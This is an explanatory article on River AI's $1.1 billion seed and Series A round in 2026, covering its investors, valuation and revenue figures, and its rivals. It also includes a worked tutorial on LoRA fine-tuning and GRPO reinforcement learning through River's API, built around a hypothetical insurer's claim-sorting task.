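# River AI's $1.1 billion funding round and company-owned AI models

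## What River AI is and what it sells

On 11 August 2026, River AI, a company in Palo Alto, California, announced that it had raised $1.1 billion from investors led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst and AMP PBC. River sells a service that lets businesses adapt existing AI models to their own work and keep the adapted models.

Axios (2026) called River "an open-source AI startup" in its report of the round. River works with models that other developers have made public and sells the means to train them further. At the time, it was not yet training its own models from scratch.

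### Renting a model, running one, changing one

A hypothetical insurer wants a model to sort incoming claims by the insurer's own rules. (River named no customers in its announcement.) Each claim arrives as a letter and a repair estimate. A small claim with no dispute about fault goes straight to payment, any claim that mentions an injury goes to a specialist desk, and a claim whose dates do not match goes to the investigators. Staff have worked this way for years, so the insurer has a large archive of old claims, each marked with the desk that should have handled it.

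A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, consists mainly of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds to any text. River's service accepts models with 35 billion to 1 trillion weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Personalized AI startup River AI raises $1.1B from consortium backed by Nvidia* (2026). Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of one, and suppliers usually bill by the token.

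The easiest option for the insurer is to rent a model. The best-known models from OpenAI and Anthropic are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and customers use the model through a paid service. The insurer writes its rules as instructions (a prompt), sends them with every claim, and pays for the tokens it sends and receives. If the rules take up 6,000 tokens and a typical claim takes up 1,000, six-sevenths of what the insurer sends is the same text each time, although suppliers often discount repeated text. If the model keeps mishandling one kind of claim, the insurer can reword the prompt, which may not help, but it can't change the weights. The developer also sets the price and the terms.

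Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and, within the license, adapt and run them. The insurer could run such a model on its own computers with the same prompt. Nobody could then withdraw the model, and the claims would never have to leave the building. This wouldn't improve the sorting, because the insurer would still be using the weights as the developer released them and including its rules with every claim. If the open-weight model is weaker than the rented one, it will send more claims to the wrong desk.

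The remaining option is to change the weights. The insurer starts with an open-weight model, called the base model, and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the narrower task. In the simplest version, a program shows the model an old claim and the right desk for it, adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more likely, and moves on to the next claim. If this works, the model learns the rules, and the prompt can shrink to little more than the claim. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, known as a checkpoint, so that the insurer can compare checkpoints and return to an earlier one if a later one does worse. The insurer's custom model is the base model with the changes from this training.

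In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. Suppose the model reasons eight times about which desk should handle an old claim, and the right answer is the injury desk. In three attempts it picks that desk and scores 1. In the other five it picks a different desk and scores 0. Training then adjusts the weights so that the reasoning in the three correct attempts becomes more likely and the reasoning in the other five less likely. The method is attractive because nobody has to write out the correct reasoning in advance, and the archive holds the right desk for each claim but probably very little about how the staff chose it.

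*RFT*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, recommends using a program to score tasks that have objectively right or wrong answers. The insurer could score claim sorting this way, but to judge whether a refusal letter is tactful, it would need another method, such as the AI model feedback that AWS offers as an alternative.

Changing the weights has drawbacks that prompting does not. Training on the archive reproduces the archive's faults. If staff too often sent honest claimants to the investigators, and the notes record those decisions as correct, the scoring program will reward the model for doing the same. Changing a rule may also require another round of training, where before someone could edit the prompt in a minute.

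### The River API

River's one product so far is the River API, an interface through which a customer's programs send commands to River's computers. Igor Babuschkin, River's co-founder and chief executive, explained it in General Catalyst's *Own Your AI Experience* (2026), an interview that the lead investor published on the day of the announcement. With an ordinary inference service, the customer sends prompts to a model with fixed weights and gets tokens back. River adds commands that update the weights. The insurer could therefore write a single program that repeatedly has the model sort a batch of old claims, scores the results and orders an update, while the model runs on River's machines. The updates go into a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the base model's weights unchanged.

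The customer supplies the data, the scoring and the program. River AI says in its press release that it will handle the rest, including moving updated weights between computers and adding or removing computers as a job requires. It charges by the token for both training and inference, so customers do not pay for chips that sit idle between jobs. Once training ends, the customer can run the custom model through the same service.

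River's most striking claim is about speed, and it has made two versions of it. According to the press release, any enterprise can "complete" a complex reinforcement learning run in 15 to 20 minutes, with no infrastructure team. Babuschkin told General Catalyst that a user with the API and a coding agent (an AI system that writes programs) can "implement" such a run in that time. Implementing a run means writing the program for it, and the training itself could then take hours. Babuschkin's version is easier to believe, because the length of a run depends on how many answers the model has to produce and how long they are, and complex tasks tend to need many long answers. An insurer planning a project has reason to ask which version River means.

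In the same press release, River promises "two to four times the cost savings relative to closed-source alternatives" but gives no worked comparison. The Next Web's *River AI raised $1.1bn to let companies train and keep their own* noted in August that these performance figures are River's own and that nobody had independently tested them.

Companies can also buy reinforcement fine-tuning from AWS, through its SageMaker AI service. River therefore overstates the change when it presents its own service as the end of an era in which a custom model took a dedicated team, specialized hardware and months of work. Its case has to rest on ease, price and the range of models.

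How easy the API is to use depends on the customer. Babuschkin told General Catalyst that the barrier to entry is very low and that a company needs little expertise in reinforcement learning. He also said that the API requires a lot of data and the ability to code, so it is not yet useful for every individual. The insurer has its archive and presumably some programmers, so it could meet those requirements. A small broker with few records and no programmers would not benefit.

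Babuschkin gives businesses two reasons to own their AI models. First, a company with a well-defined task may be better served by a small model that is cheap to run and gets that task right every time than by a large general one. Second, he argues that companies give away much of what makes their business work when they let the big AI laboratories train on their data. This second argument applies only if a laboratory does train on a customer's data, which depends on their contract.

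### Babuschkin and the founding team

Babuschkin started out in physics. He left the field because of the results that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was publishing around 2015 and 2016, including AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. At DeepMind he worked on WaveNet, a system that generates speech. He was also on the team behind AlphaStar, which in 2019 could defeat top-ranked players of the video game StarCraft, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Co-Founder of xAI Departs the Company*. SiliconANGLE reports that he also worked on AlphaCode, an early system that could perform competitively in a programming contest. At OpenAI he helped with large training runs. He says he joined because the company's belief in scale seemed to be producing results with the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

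In 2023 he founded xAI with Elon Musk. Verdict reported his account that he built many of the tools xAI's staff used to launch and manage training jobs, and later oversaw engineering across infrastructure, products and applied AI. His work on those tools is the most relevant to River, because the River API lets people outside the company launch and manage training jobs.

He left xAI in August 2025 to set up a venture capital firm, Babuschkin Ventures, to support research on AI safety and back startups that "advance humanity". He said the idea came from a dinner with Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, where they discussed how to build AI systems safely. About eight months later he had his own AI company, River, whose announcement did not mention the venture firm. Many others also left xAI. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that six of the twelve founding members had left by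 February 2026, and all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left by August, according to The Next Web.

River has disclosed little about the rest of its founding team. Its press release calls Babuschkin a co-founder but names no others, and says the team has experience at xAI and Tesla. A job site carrying River's recruitment notice, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, also lists four "key team members" without their roles or previous employers: James Longino, Dmytro Soboliev, Bowen Wang and Ievgen Soboliev.

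### Two months old or four

River incorporated in Nevada on 20 April 2026, according to Let's Data Science's *Igor Babuschkin Seeks Up to $1B for River AI*, which attributes the date to documents that Forbes reviewed. The public first heard of the company on 14 May through Forbes' *xAI Cofounder Igor Babuschkin In Talks To Raise Up To $1 Billion* (2026), when it was still unclear what River would work on. River launched on 10 June, with a post by Babuschkin about its aims and early access to the River API. The funding announcement followed on 11 August.

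Reports of the funding give River AI two different ages because they count from different dates. TechCrunch's headline, *General Catalyst leads $1.1B round into 2-month-old River AI*, fits the June launch, 62 days before the announcement. The Next Web's "roughly four months" counts from the incorporation, 113 days before the announcement. Work may not have begun on either date. In the General Catalyst interview, Babuschkin says that "we" built a team, datasets and training infrastructure from scratch in about two years, but he must be referring to xAI, not River AI. He is arguing there that an American company can catch up with Chinese developers.

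Babuschkin reports that early users find River's API reliable and scalable, but outside developers had had access to it for at most two months on the day of the announcement.

### The personal AI that River wants to build

River is starting with model training for businesses. In the launch post, which was online in June although SiliconANGLE dates it to July, Babuschkin described the long-term goal as personal AI that adapts to its user's preferences. "It is yours, not rented, and you have real control over it," he wrote. He also said River's engineers would work on more than software. River's recruitment notice describes the mission as building a personal AI that each individual owns and shapes, with personal hardware to run it close at hand, new interfaces and new training systems. River presents this as a different approach to alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend,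 because it would fit a model to each user, while the large laboratories fit one model to billions.

In Babuschkin's example, a user tells the AI to write code differently, or to speak more casually next time, and the AI changes "at the weight level", so that the change lasts. The user provides only one sentence, with no examples or score, whereas the insurer has thousands of old claims and a program that can mark every answer right or wrong. "That's not really possible today," Babuschkin told General Catalyst, though he expects the right research to make it possible. He also said that River wants to release tools for consumers eventually, but that its present work is heavily focused on businesses.

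The hardware is at a similarly early stage. SiliconANGLE found a job posting for a custom chip with a built-in machine learning accelerator, along with plans for a compiler that would convert customers' models to run on it. The press release describes River as "building" new hardware but gives no specifications or date. According to SiliconANGLE, River plans to add software features next, for "personalization and continual learning for agents" (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps).

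River also intends to train its own models from scratch and is advertising for researchers to design them. Babuschkin would give away the weights because, he argues, such models learn from what all of humanity has written. River would earn money from the tools for customizing them. He also has a commercial motive for building the models, since River's present business depends on a steady supply of good base models from other developers, who have no obligation to provide them. Much of the work on open-weight models happens in China, and he told General Catalyst that the Chinese laboratories might stop releasing their models or restrict them.

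## The $1.1 billion round and the company's finances since

General Catalyst and AMP PBC co-led the round. Nvidia and AMD's venture arm, AMD Ventures, joined as strategic investors. This means the two chipmakers have business reasons to want River to succeed, beyond any profit on their shares. Y Combinator, which runs a program for very young startups, and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, also invested. River AI's list of backers ends with "and others", and the company has not published how much any investor paid.

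### A seed round and a Series A together

Fenwick, the law firm that represented River, describes the $1.1 billion as "Seed and Series A funding". A seed round is usually a startup's first substantial money from investors, and it pays for building a first product. A Series A normally comes later, once the startup has a working product, early customers or other evidence for investors to judge.

Startups often need a year or more to get from a seed round to a Series A. River completed both within 113 days of its incorporation, so an outsider can infer less than usual from the "Series A" label about how far the company had come. River has not disclosed the date or size of either part.

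### What a $5 billion valuation would mean

River disclosed no valuation in August. In May, Forbes cited people familiar with the talks in reporting that River hoped to raise up to $1 billion at a valuation of up to $5 billion. Later summaries of the deal also put the valuation at about $5 billion and credit the figure to the New York Times. Both figures come from press reports about a private negotiation.

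A valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. It can exclude the money investors are putting in (pre-money) or include it (post-money), and the difference is considerable for a round as large as River's. If the $5 billion valuation is post-money, $1.1 billion buys 22 percent of the company (1.1/5). The founders, staff and any earlier shareholders keep 78 percent, worth $3.9 billion on paper. If the $5 billion is pre-money, the company is worth $6.1 billion after the round, and the investors hold about 18 percent (1.1/6.1).

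Both results assume that everyone paid the same price per share, which may be wrong for a seed round and a Series A. As a hypothetical example, if River first sold 20 percent of itself for $200 million, at a post-money valuation of $1 billion, and then sold 18 percent for $900 million, at a post-money valuation of $5 billion, the second sale would dilute the seed investors' stake to 16.4 percent. The two groups together would own 34.4 percent, for the same $1.1 billion and at the same final valuation. The reported valuation is therefore not enough to calculate the investors' stake.

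Babuschkin may be one of those investors. Forbes' sources said he was putting in up to $100 million of his own money, which would buy 2 percent at a $5 billion post-money valuation, in addition to any stake he holds as a founder. River did not list him among the investors in August. The Next Web wrote that the round exceeded the goal of up to $1 billion that Forbes had reported. This is right if the goal included Babuschkin's money. If it covered only outside investors, River may have met it exactly, by raising $1 billion from them and $100 million from Babuschkin.

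### Why General Catalyst invested

General Catalyst expects open models to take over most AI use. In the introduction to its interview with Babuschkin, it says "a growing number of researchers" believe this will happen within a few years, and concludes that the advantage will then pass to whoever owns a model. Marc Bhargava, a managing director at the firm, gave a more commercial reason in River's press release, saying that companies have lacked a cost-efficient way to train and own custom models. Hemant Taneja, General Catalyst's chief executive, added that American leadership in AI requires leadership in open-weight models. In the interview, he described his firm's purpose as giving founders an advantage in a market with very large technology companies.

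The forecast could come true without making River much money. Babuschkin told Taneja that most people will use open models, since few will see a reason to pay a high price when the weights are free. He was talking about the closed laboratories, but free weights also limit what River can charge, because a customer who starts from a free base model can take it to any other company that offers to train and run it. General Catalyst is therefore betting that River's tools will be good enough for customers to pay extra for them, or cheap enough to run that River can profit at low prices.

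Y Combinator and Temasek gave no reasons for investing in the announcement. Y Combinator may have invested because many of the startups it funds build products on AI models and could become River's customers.

### AMP, an investor that also supplies computing power

The other, less familiar lead investor, AMP PBC, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Its founder, Anjney Midha, was a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where he helped startups get graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. Roof reported in *Andreessen Horowitz General Partner Midha to Establish Compute Firm* that Midha told colleagues AMP would "provide compute and capital to frontier AI teams".

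According to Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash*, AMP pools chip capacity from several cloud companies, rather than owning the chips, and allocates it to research teams as they need it. Midha describes this as "kind of like a dorm meal plan". His model is PJM Interconnect, which coordinates the electricity grid across part of the eastern United States. A young AI company that rents its own chips typically has to commit to a fixed number for a long period and pay for them even when it has no work for them. If many companies share a pool, one can use the chips while another is idle.

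The arrangement would suit River because its customers pay by the token, which leaves River to cover the cost of idle chips or pass it to a supplier. A customer may start a large training run on Monday and do nothing for the rest of the week. With a shared pool, River could take many chips on Monday and return most of them on Tuesday.

It is unclear whether River has such access. The funding announcement mentions no supply deal. AMP's *Key Facts and Figures* (2026), a fact sheet dated 17 May, names six founding members of its computing pool, including the French model developer Mistral and the voice company ElevenLabs, but not River. River had not yet launched, so its absence is only weak evidence that it lacks access now. The fact sheet also lists Y Combinator as a partner of AMP, so these two River investors were already working together.

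AMP's own resources were still modest in May. It expected 200 megawatts of data center capacity, measured by electricity draw, to come online by the end of 2026, and its target was 1.9 gigawatts over five years. Investors had committed $1.3 billion to it since January. Half of River's round would have been $550 million, or 42 percent of that $1.3 billion. AMP may have paid much less than half, or raised more money over the summer. It may also have contributed computing time in place of some cash, as investors in AI companies sometimes do. River announced "$1.1 billion in funding" without specifying that it was all cash.

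### Chipmakers that fund their customers

Nvidia and AMD both sell the chips that a service like River's runs on, which is probably why they invested, though neither explained its reasons in the announcement. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD on the deal, also describes both investments as strategic.

When a company rents a closed model, the model's developer chooses the chips. A few developers buy on a huge scale and can bargain over price, and some also use chips from Google or Amazon. If thousands of businesses train their own models, Nvidia gets more buyers and depends less on the largest ones. The Next Web reported that Nvidia also signed an open letter on American leadership in open-weight models, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign. AMD has a further reason to invest, because developers have written most AI training software for Nvidia's chips first. An investment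 makes River more likely to make its system work well on AMD's chips.

Critics of such deals object that some of the money returns to the investor as sales. Suppose Nvidia pays $100 million for shares in a startup, and the startup spends $60 million of it renting Nvidia chips from a cloud company, which then orders more chips from Nvidia. Nvidia reports the order as a sale, although its own cash helped pay for it. Investors who use Nvidia's sales to measure demand for AI will overestimate that demand. If the startup then fails, Nvidia loses both its investment and a customer.

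The objection that the funding is circular has less force against River than against investments of tens of billions of dollars in the biggest laboratories. River needs chips whoever funds it, and most of its known investors do not make any. Nvidia also gets shares that could gain value. Even if River spent the entire $1.1 billion on Nvidia's products, that would be less than 1 percent of Nvidia's annual sales. For River, the question is mainly whether customers pay more for training and inference than the chips cost. If they do, their money will soon replace the investors', and the source of the first $1.1 billion will stop mattering. If they pay less, River is using investors' money to buy computing time for its customers, and it will need another round.

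Nvidia also backs one of River's rivals, Fireworks AI, a larger company that runs and customizes open-weight models. It invested in Fireworks again in July, as Reuters' *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks valued at $17.5 billion in latest funding* (2026) reported. Nvidia can sell chips whichever of the two wins a customer. River's own chip plans could in theory make it a competitor to Nvidia, but River describes hardware that sits close to an individual user, while Nvidia makes most of its money from data centers.

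### What the money has to pay for

River has not published how it will divide the $1.1 billion among its announced plans. In the press release it says only that the round will "accelerate" its mission. River has to rent or buy computing power for the API before customers pay for it. It also wants to design a chip and, according to SiliconANGLE, have it made with "advanced foundry nodes", the newest and most expensive manufacturing processes. Designing a chip for these processes can cost hundreds of millions of dollars before a factory delivers the first usable one. River also wants to train its own base models from scratch and give them away.

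McLaughlin, Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported in *Reflection AI Targets $1 Billion to Take on Meta, DeepSeek* that Reflection AI, a startup founded by former DeepMind researchers, was in talks to raise more than $1 billion to develop open-source language models. River has roughly that sum for its models, chip and training service combined, so it will probably have to raise more, postpone some of that work or earn a good deal from the API.

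### Other first rounds of a billion dollars or more

Forbes counted River among the "neolabs", a recent wave of AI research companies, many founded by former staff of the big laboratories. A first round of more than $1 billion was still rare in August 2026, though less unusual than it would have been a few years earlier.

The closest comparison is Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded in early 2025. That July, she announced that it had raised $2 billion, and press reports put its valuation at $12 billion. It had no product yet, although Murati promised one within a couple of months. Its first product, Tinker, came out in October 2025 and lets customers fine-tune open-weight models with LoRA adapters on the company's computers, much as the River API does. River's investors therefore backed a second company with a similar first product,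 ten months later and at less than half the reported valuation.

AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, announced a funding round of about $1.03 billion in March 2026. It was still at the research stage and had no product, but planned to build models that learn how the physical world behaves. Its pre-money valuation was $3.5 billion, so the investors got about 23 percent of the company, close to the 22 percent that River's investors would hold in the simplest case.

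Reflection's talks are a slightly different case because the company had raised smaller sums before. River stands out because it already had something to sell, whereas investors in Thinking Machines Lab and AMI Labs could judge only the founders and their plans. But two months of early access provides little evidence about a business, and River published no revenue figure in August.

### The $100 million run rate

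River gave its first revenue figure in November 2026, when it said its annualized run rate had reached $100 million. It hoped to reach $200 million. Some of the business was on-premises, with River's software running on computers the customer controls. River also named the AI search company Perplexity as a design partner.

An annualized run rate is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year. If River multiplied one month's revenue by twelve, a $100 million run rate means that it took in about $8.3 million that month. A $200 million run rate would mean about $16.7 million a month. River need not have earned $100 million in total to reach the first figure. If its monthly revenue had risen evenly from zero in June to $8.3 million in November, it would have earned about $25 million over that period.

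The figure is still impressive for a company that launched in June, if the revenue lasts. That depends partly on how customers pay, because revenue from those who pay by the token can vary widely from month to month. A customer might spend $2 million on training in October and then need only a little inference in November, because its model is finished. Multiplying October's revenue by twelve would count that training run twelve times.

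The on-premises business may be more or less steady, depending on the contracts. A yearly license fee is easy to annualize because the customer has agreed to pay it for the year, but a one-time installation fee or hardware sale is not. On-premises work could also be more profitable for River, since the customer pays for the computers and electricity.

The run rate alone leaves out most of what an investor or a cautious customer would want to know:

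- **Contracts.** How many customers have committed to spend a fixed amount, and for how long? A customer who pays by the token can leave at any time.
- **Margins.** How much of the $8.3 million a month is left after River has paid for computing power? If the chips cost $9 million, River loses more money as it grows.
- **Customer concentration.** If one customer pays $4 million a month, it accounts for almost half the revenue, and losing it would cut the run rate to about $52 million.

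It would also help to know how much of River's revenue comes from companies that share investors with it. A startup that buys from River on a shared investor's advice is a real customer, but its purchase is weaker evidence that companies without such ties want the service.

### Perplexity as a design partner

A design partner is an early customer that tries a product and helps shape it, often in exchange for a lower price or the developer's close attention. It is unclear from the term whether Perplexity pays River, or how much.

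Perplexity's interest as a customer suggests that the API is useful to specialists, since the company already knew how to customize open-weight models. PulseAugur's *Perplexity details research on SFT+RL pipeline for accurate, efficient AI answers*, a machine-written summary, describes how Perplexity trained models from Alibaba's Qwen family to answer questions using web search. Perplexity first fine-tuned them to follow instructions and behave safely. It then used reinforcement learning, with a score that put correctness and users' preferences first, so that a plausible wrong answer would not earn a reward. By Perplexity's own account, the resulting models were at least as factual as OpenAI's GPT models and cost less.

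Perplexity is a poor test of River's broader promise that a company can customize a model without a specialist team, because Perplexity had such a team before River existed. Success at the insurer in the earlier example would be better evidence. The partnership also doesn't mean that Perplexity has settled on River, since Sacra's *Fireworks AI* lists Perplexity as a Fireworks customer.

### River beside Fireworks

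Fireworks, which former Meta engineers founded in 2022, was far ahead of River. Fireworks AI (2026) announced in July that its annualized run rate had passed $1 billion, five times the level of a year earlier. That is more than $83 million a month, ten times River's figure for November. Sacra had estimated Fireworks's run rate at $800 million in May. If that estimate is right, Fireworks added about $200 million in two months, twice River's November run rate.

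The two companies also make nearly the same pitch. Fireworks AI's *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR* includes the heading "Every company must own its intelligence". Fireworks published the post less than a month before Babuschkin said he had started River "to allow people and companies to own their intelligence". In the post, Fireworks says it processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, over 95 percent of them from models specialized on customers' own data. This supports River's basic idea, because businesses already use customized models on a very large scale. It also means that River has to win many of its customers from a company that already offers customization.

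Fireworks' revenue averages about 7 cents per million tokens, based on a run rate of $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day, and 40 trillion tokens a day. This average is rough because Fireworks also rents out dedicated and reserved capacity, but a business charging that price needs enormous volume and tight control of its computing costs. At the same average, River would have to process about 4 trillion tokens a day to reach $100 million a year. River may earn more per token, since it emphasizes training.

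Investors appear to have paid more per dollar of revenue for River than for Fireworks. Fireworks' July valuation was $17.5 billion, about 17.5 times its run rate. That valuation is post-money, according to Orrick's *Fireworks AI Closes Over $1.5 Billion in Series D Funding* (2026), so the $1.505 billion bought about 8.6 percent of the company. River's reported $5 billion valuation is 50 times its November run rate, and would be 25 times if the run rate reached $200 million. The comparison is unfair to River in one respect, because its investors set their price by August, when the company had barely started selling.

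Valuations across the industry have risen quickly since. In October, people familiar with the talks told Business Insider that Fireworks wanted a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion. Nexithon Technologies calculated in *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026) that the upper figure is about 40 times Fireworks' July revenue run rate, the latest it had disclosed. Modal, another company that rents out computing power for AI, more than tripled its valuation in five months, from $4.65 billion to $15.75 billion.

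Eleven days before the report of those talks, Fireworks disclosed that an intruder had used internal credentials to reach environment variables in a limited number of customers' evaluation jobs. These settings often contain passwords and access keys. Incidents like this give businesses a reason to keep custom models on their own computers, which could help River's on-premises sales. But River's hosted API exposes customers to the same kind of risk.

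## How a customer trains a model through River's API

Suppose the insurer's archive holds 20,000 old claims. Before training, the insurer sets aside 2,000 that the training program will never use. The insurer can later test the custom model on these to check whether it has learned to sort claims or has only memorized the archive.

The insurer's programmers then install River AI's *river-client*, a free package for using the API from Python. A short example published with the package covers most of a simple training run. Its base model is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-FP8, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The last three parts of the model's name mean that it has 35 billion weights, uses about 3 billion of them for any one token, and stores each weight in 8 bits.

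### Testing the base model first

The first command in the example, `sample`, gets an answer from the base model as its developer released it. To find out how much it could gain from training, the insurer can use this command to send the base model the 2,000 set-aside claims, with the sorting rules in the prompt, and count the right answers. If the model picks the right desk for 1,560 claims, the custom model has to beat 78 percent. If it gets 1,960 right, or 98 percent, training can add little accuracy, and the main reason left to train is to shorten the prompt.

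*When (and How) to Post-Train Your Own AI Models*, a page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, recommends the same order. It advises companies to try prompting before they train anything, and to start work on their own model by curating good data from their own product.

The insurer should test several base models at this stage, because it can't move an adapter from one to another later. Training tunes the adapter's weights to the fixed weights of one base model, so they would be close to useless with a different one.

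### What the LoRA adapter changes

Next, the program opens a training session and requests a LoRA adapter of rank 16.

Most of a language model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and repeatedly multiplies such lists by matrices. Multiplying a list x by a matrix W gives a new list, Wx. Full fine-tuning can change every number in W. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps W fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so the model computes (W + BA)x instead of Wx.

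If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so each holds 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072. LoRA therefore trains 0.8 percent as many numbers as full fine-tuning would. The product BA still has the same shape as W, so it can change every entry in W.

The saving limits what BA can represent, as a small example shows. Let B be a column with the entries 1, 2 and 0, and let A be a row with the entries 3, 0 and 1. The rank is 1, and BA is a grid of nine numbers with the rows (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Six numbers produce nine, but every row is a multiple of A, as it would be for any choice of B and A. At rank 16, every row of BA is a combination of the 16 rows of A. A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to 16, and B expands those 16 to 4,096 again, so everything the adapter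 contributes at that point in the model has to pass through 16 numbers.

SiliconANGLE described LoRA as adding a small number of artificial neurons to the model, which is a fair way to picture those 16 numbers. For a business, the usual alternative is full fine-tuning, which starts from the same released weights as LoRA, although SiliconANGLE described the standard alternative as retraining the model from scratch.

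At the start of training, programs normally fill A with small random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, so the custom model behaves exactly like the base model. If the training goes badly, the insurer can remove the adapter and get the base model back unchanged.

Whether 0.8 percent is enough depends on how much the model has to learn. Thinking Machines, whose Tinker service also trains only LoRA adapters, says in its documentation that it believes LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning in many important uses, especially reinforcement learning. It cites its own *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). The company sells LoRA training, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but a simple argument also supports it for reinforcement learning. A score of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, so if the insurer's run produces 30,000 scored answers, the scores contain at most 30,000 bits.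 The adapter for a single matrix has 131,072 numbers in which to store what the model learns from them.

An adapter is more likely to fall short when the training data is large and full of new facts. Suppose the insurer wanted its model to know the wording of every policy it had sold in 40 years, about 500 million tokens of text. A small adapter could run out of room for that text long before full fine-tuning would. The insurer could raise the rank, for example to 64, which would give a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix 524,288 trained numbers, or 3.1 percent of the full count. It could also keep the policies in a database and have a program copy the relevant one into the prompt, which is usually safer when the exact wording matters. River AI mentions only LoRA-based training in its listing on AWS's online marketplace, so a customer who needs full fine-tuning would probably have to go elsewhere.

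### Training on marked examples

In River's example, two commands train the model. The first, `forward_backward`, runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error, and calculates whether raising or lowering each adapter weight slightly would reduce that error. The second, `optim_step`, moves each adapter weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

The example measures error by cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If a claim should go to the injury desk and the model gave that desk a probability of 0.25, the error is 1.39. The error would be 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and 4.61 at 0.01, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

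The customer also sets the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. It is 0.0001 in the example. Too high a rate can damage the base model's existing abilities, while too low a rate makes the run longer and more expensive.

River's example makes a single update. With 18,000 claims left for training and 64 in each batch, the insurer would need 282 updates to use every claim once. For simple sorting, it could stop training after those updates. Reinforcement learning is worth the extra work if the hard claims take reasoning that is missing from the archive.

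### Training on scored answers

For reinforcement learning, the insurer's program uses `sample` to get several answers to each old claim and checks them against the archive. A common way to turn the results into weight updates is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which rates each answer against the others for the same claim.

Suppose a long letter about a dented bumper mentions a sore neck in its last line. The right desk is the injury desk, and the model picks it in two of eight attempts. Those two answers earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is 0.433. An answer's score is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation:

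- for a correct answer, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- for a wrong answer, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The update makes the tokens in the two correct answers more likely, with a weight of 1.73, and the tokens in the six wrong answers less likely, with a weight of −0.58. This is close to cross-entropy training on the model's own answers, except that each answer has its own weight, which is negative for wrong answers.

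The method is crude because it gives every token in an answer the same score. If an attempt mentions the sore neck and contains a page of good reasoning but names the wrong desk in the last line, the good reasoning gets −0.58 along with the mistake. Over thousands of answers, good reasoning should still score better overall because it appears more often in successful attempts.

An answer's score also depends on how the rest of its group did:

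| Correct answers out of 8 | Score of each correct answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success or failure therefore has a large effect. When all eight answers earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that claim.

Older methods compare each answer with an estimate from a second model. According to RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many early attempts to reproduce ChatGPT's training used PPO, a method that needs a separate "value model" to estimate how well an answer is likely to do. Later projects saved memory by using simpler methods that don't need a value model. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

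Many versions also keep the model from changing too much from its starting point. RLHF Book describes a method in which a frozen copy of the starting model calculates how likely it would have been to write the same answer. The program then reduces the reward if the two models have diverged. With a LoRA adapter, the base model with the adapter switched off can serve as the frozen copy.

None of this is specific to River. Fireworks AI publishes its own GRPO recipe, in which the frozen copy is optional. Other recipes calculate the score differently. A simplified one on Mintlify, a documentation site, subtracts the average but skips the division, so the correct answers in the bumper example would score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. RLOO, one of the methods in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, compares each answer with the average of the others, for scores of +0.86 and −0.29.

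Babuschkin told General Catalyst that customers can specify exactly how the API updates the weights, so they should be able to use any of these variants. River's published example shows only the cross-entropy setting and has no command for scoring, which the customer's own program handles. The three main commands, `forward_backward`, `optim_step` and `sample`, have the same names as Tinker's. A customer could probably adapt a training program written for one service to work with the other.

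The sample experiment in *RL training loop*, a page in Thinking Machines' Tinker documentation, finishes after 57 updates. If the insurer's run were as long and used 64 claims per update, with eight answers to each claim, the model would produce 29,184 answers. A person who spent a minute on each answer would need about 486 hours to score them all, so the insurer has to be able to automate the scoring.

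### Choosing a checkpoint and putting it to work

River lets customers save checkpoints for later inference or further training, according to its marketplace listing. The insurer should save them periodically and test each one on claims outside the training set. The average reward during training is a poor measure of progress because it can keep rising while the model memorizes old claims or finds a flaw in the scoring.

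Suppose the checkpoint after 20 updates sorts 88 percent of the test claims correctly, the one after 40 updates 93 percent, and the last one 91 percent. The insurer would pick the middle one, but its score is probably a little too high, because the best of three results is likely to have benefited from luck. The insurer can avoid this bias by splitting its 2,000 set-aside claims in half, using one half to choose the checkpoint and the other to measure it once. With 1,000 claims and a result near 93 percent, the margin of error is about plus or minus 1.6 points. The difference between 93 and 91 percent could therefore be partly chance, but the improvement over the base model's 78 percent is too large for chance to explain.

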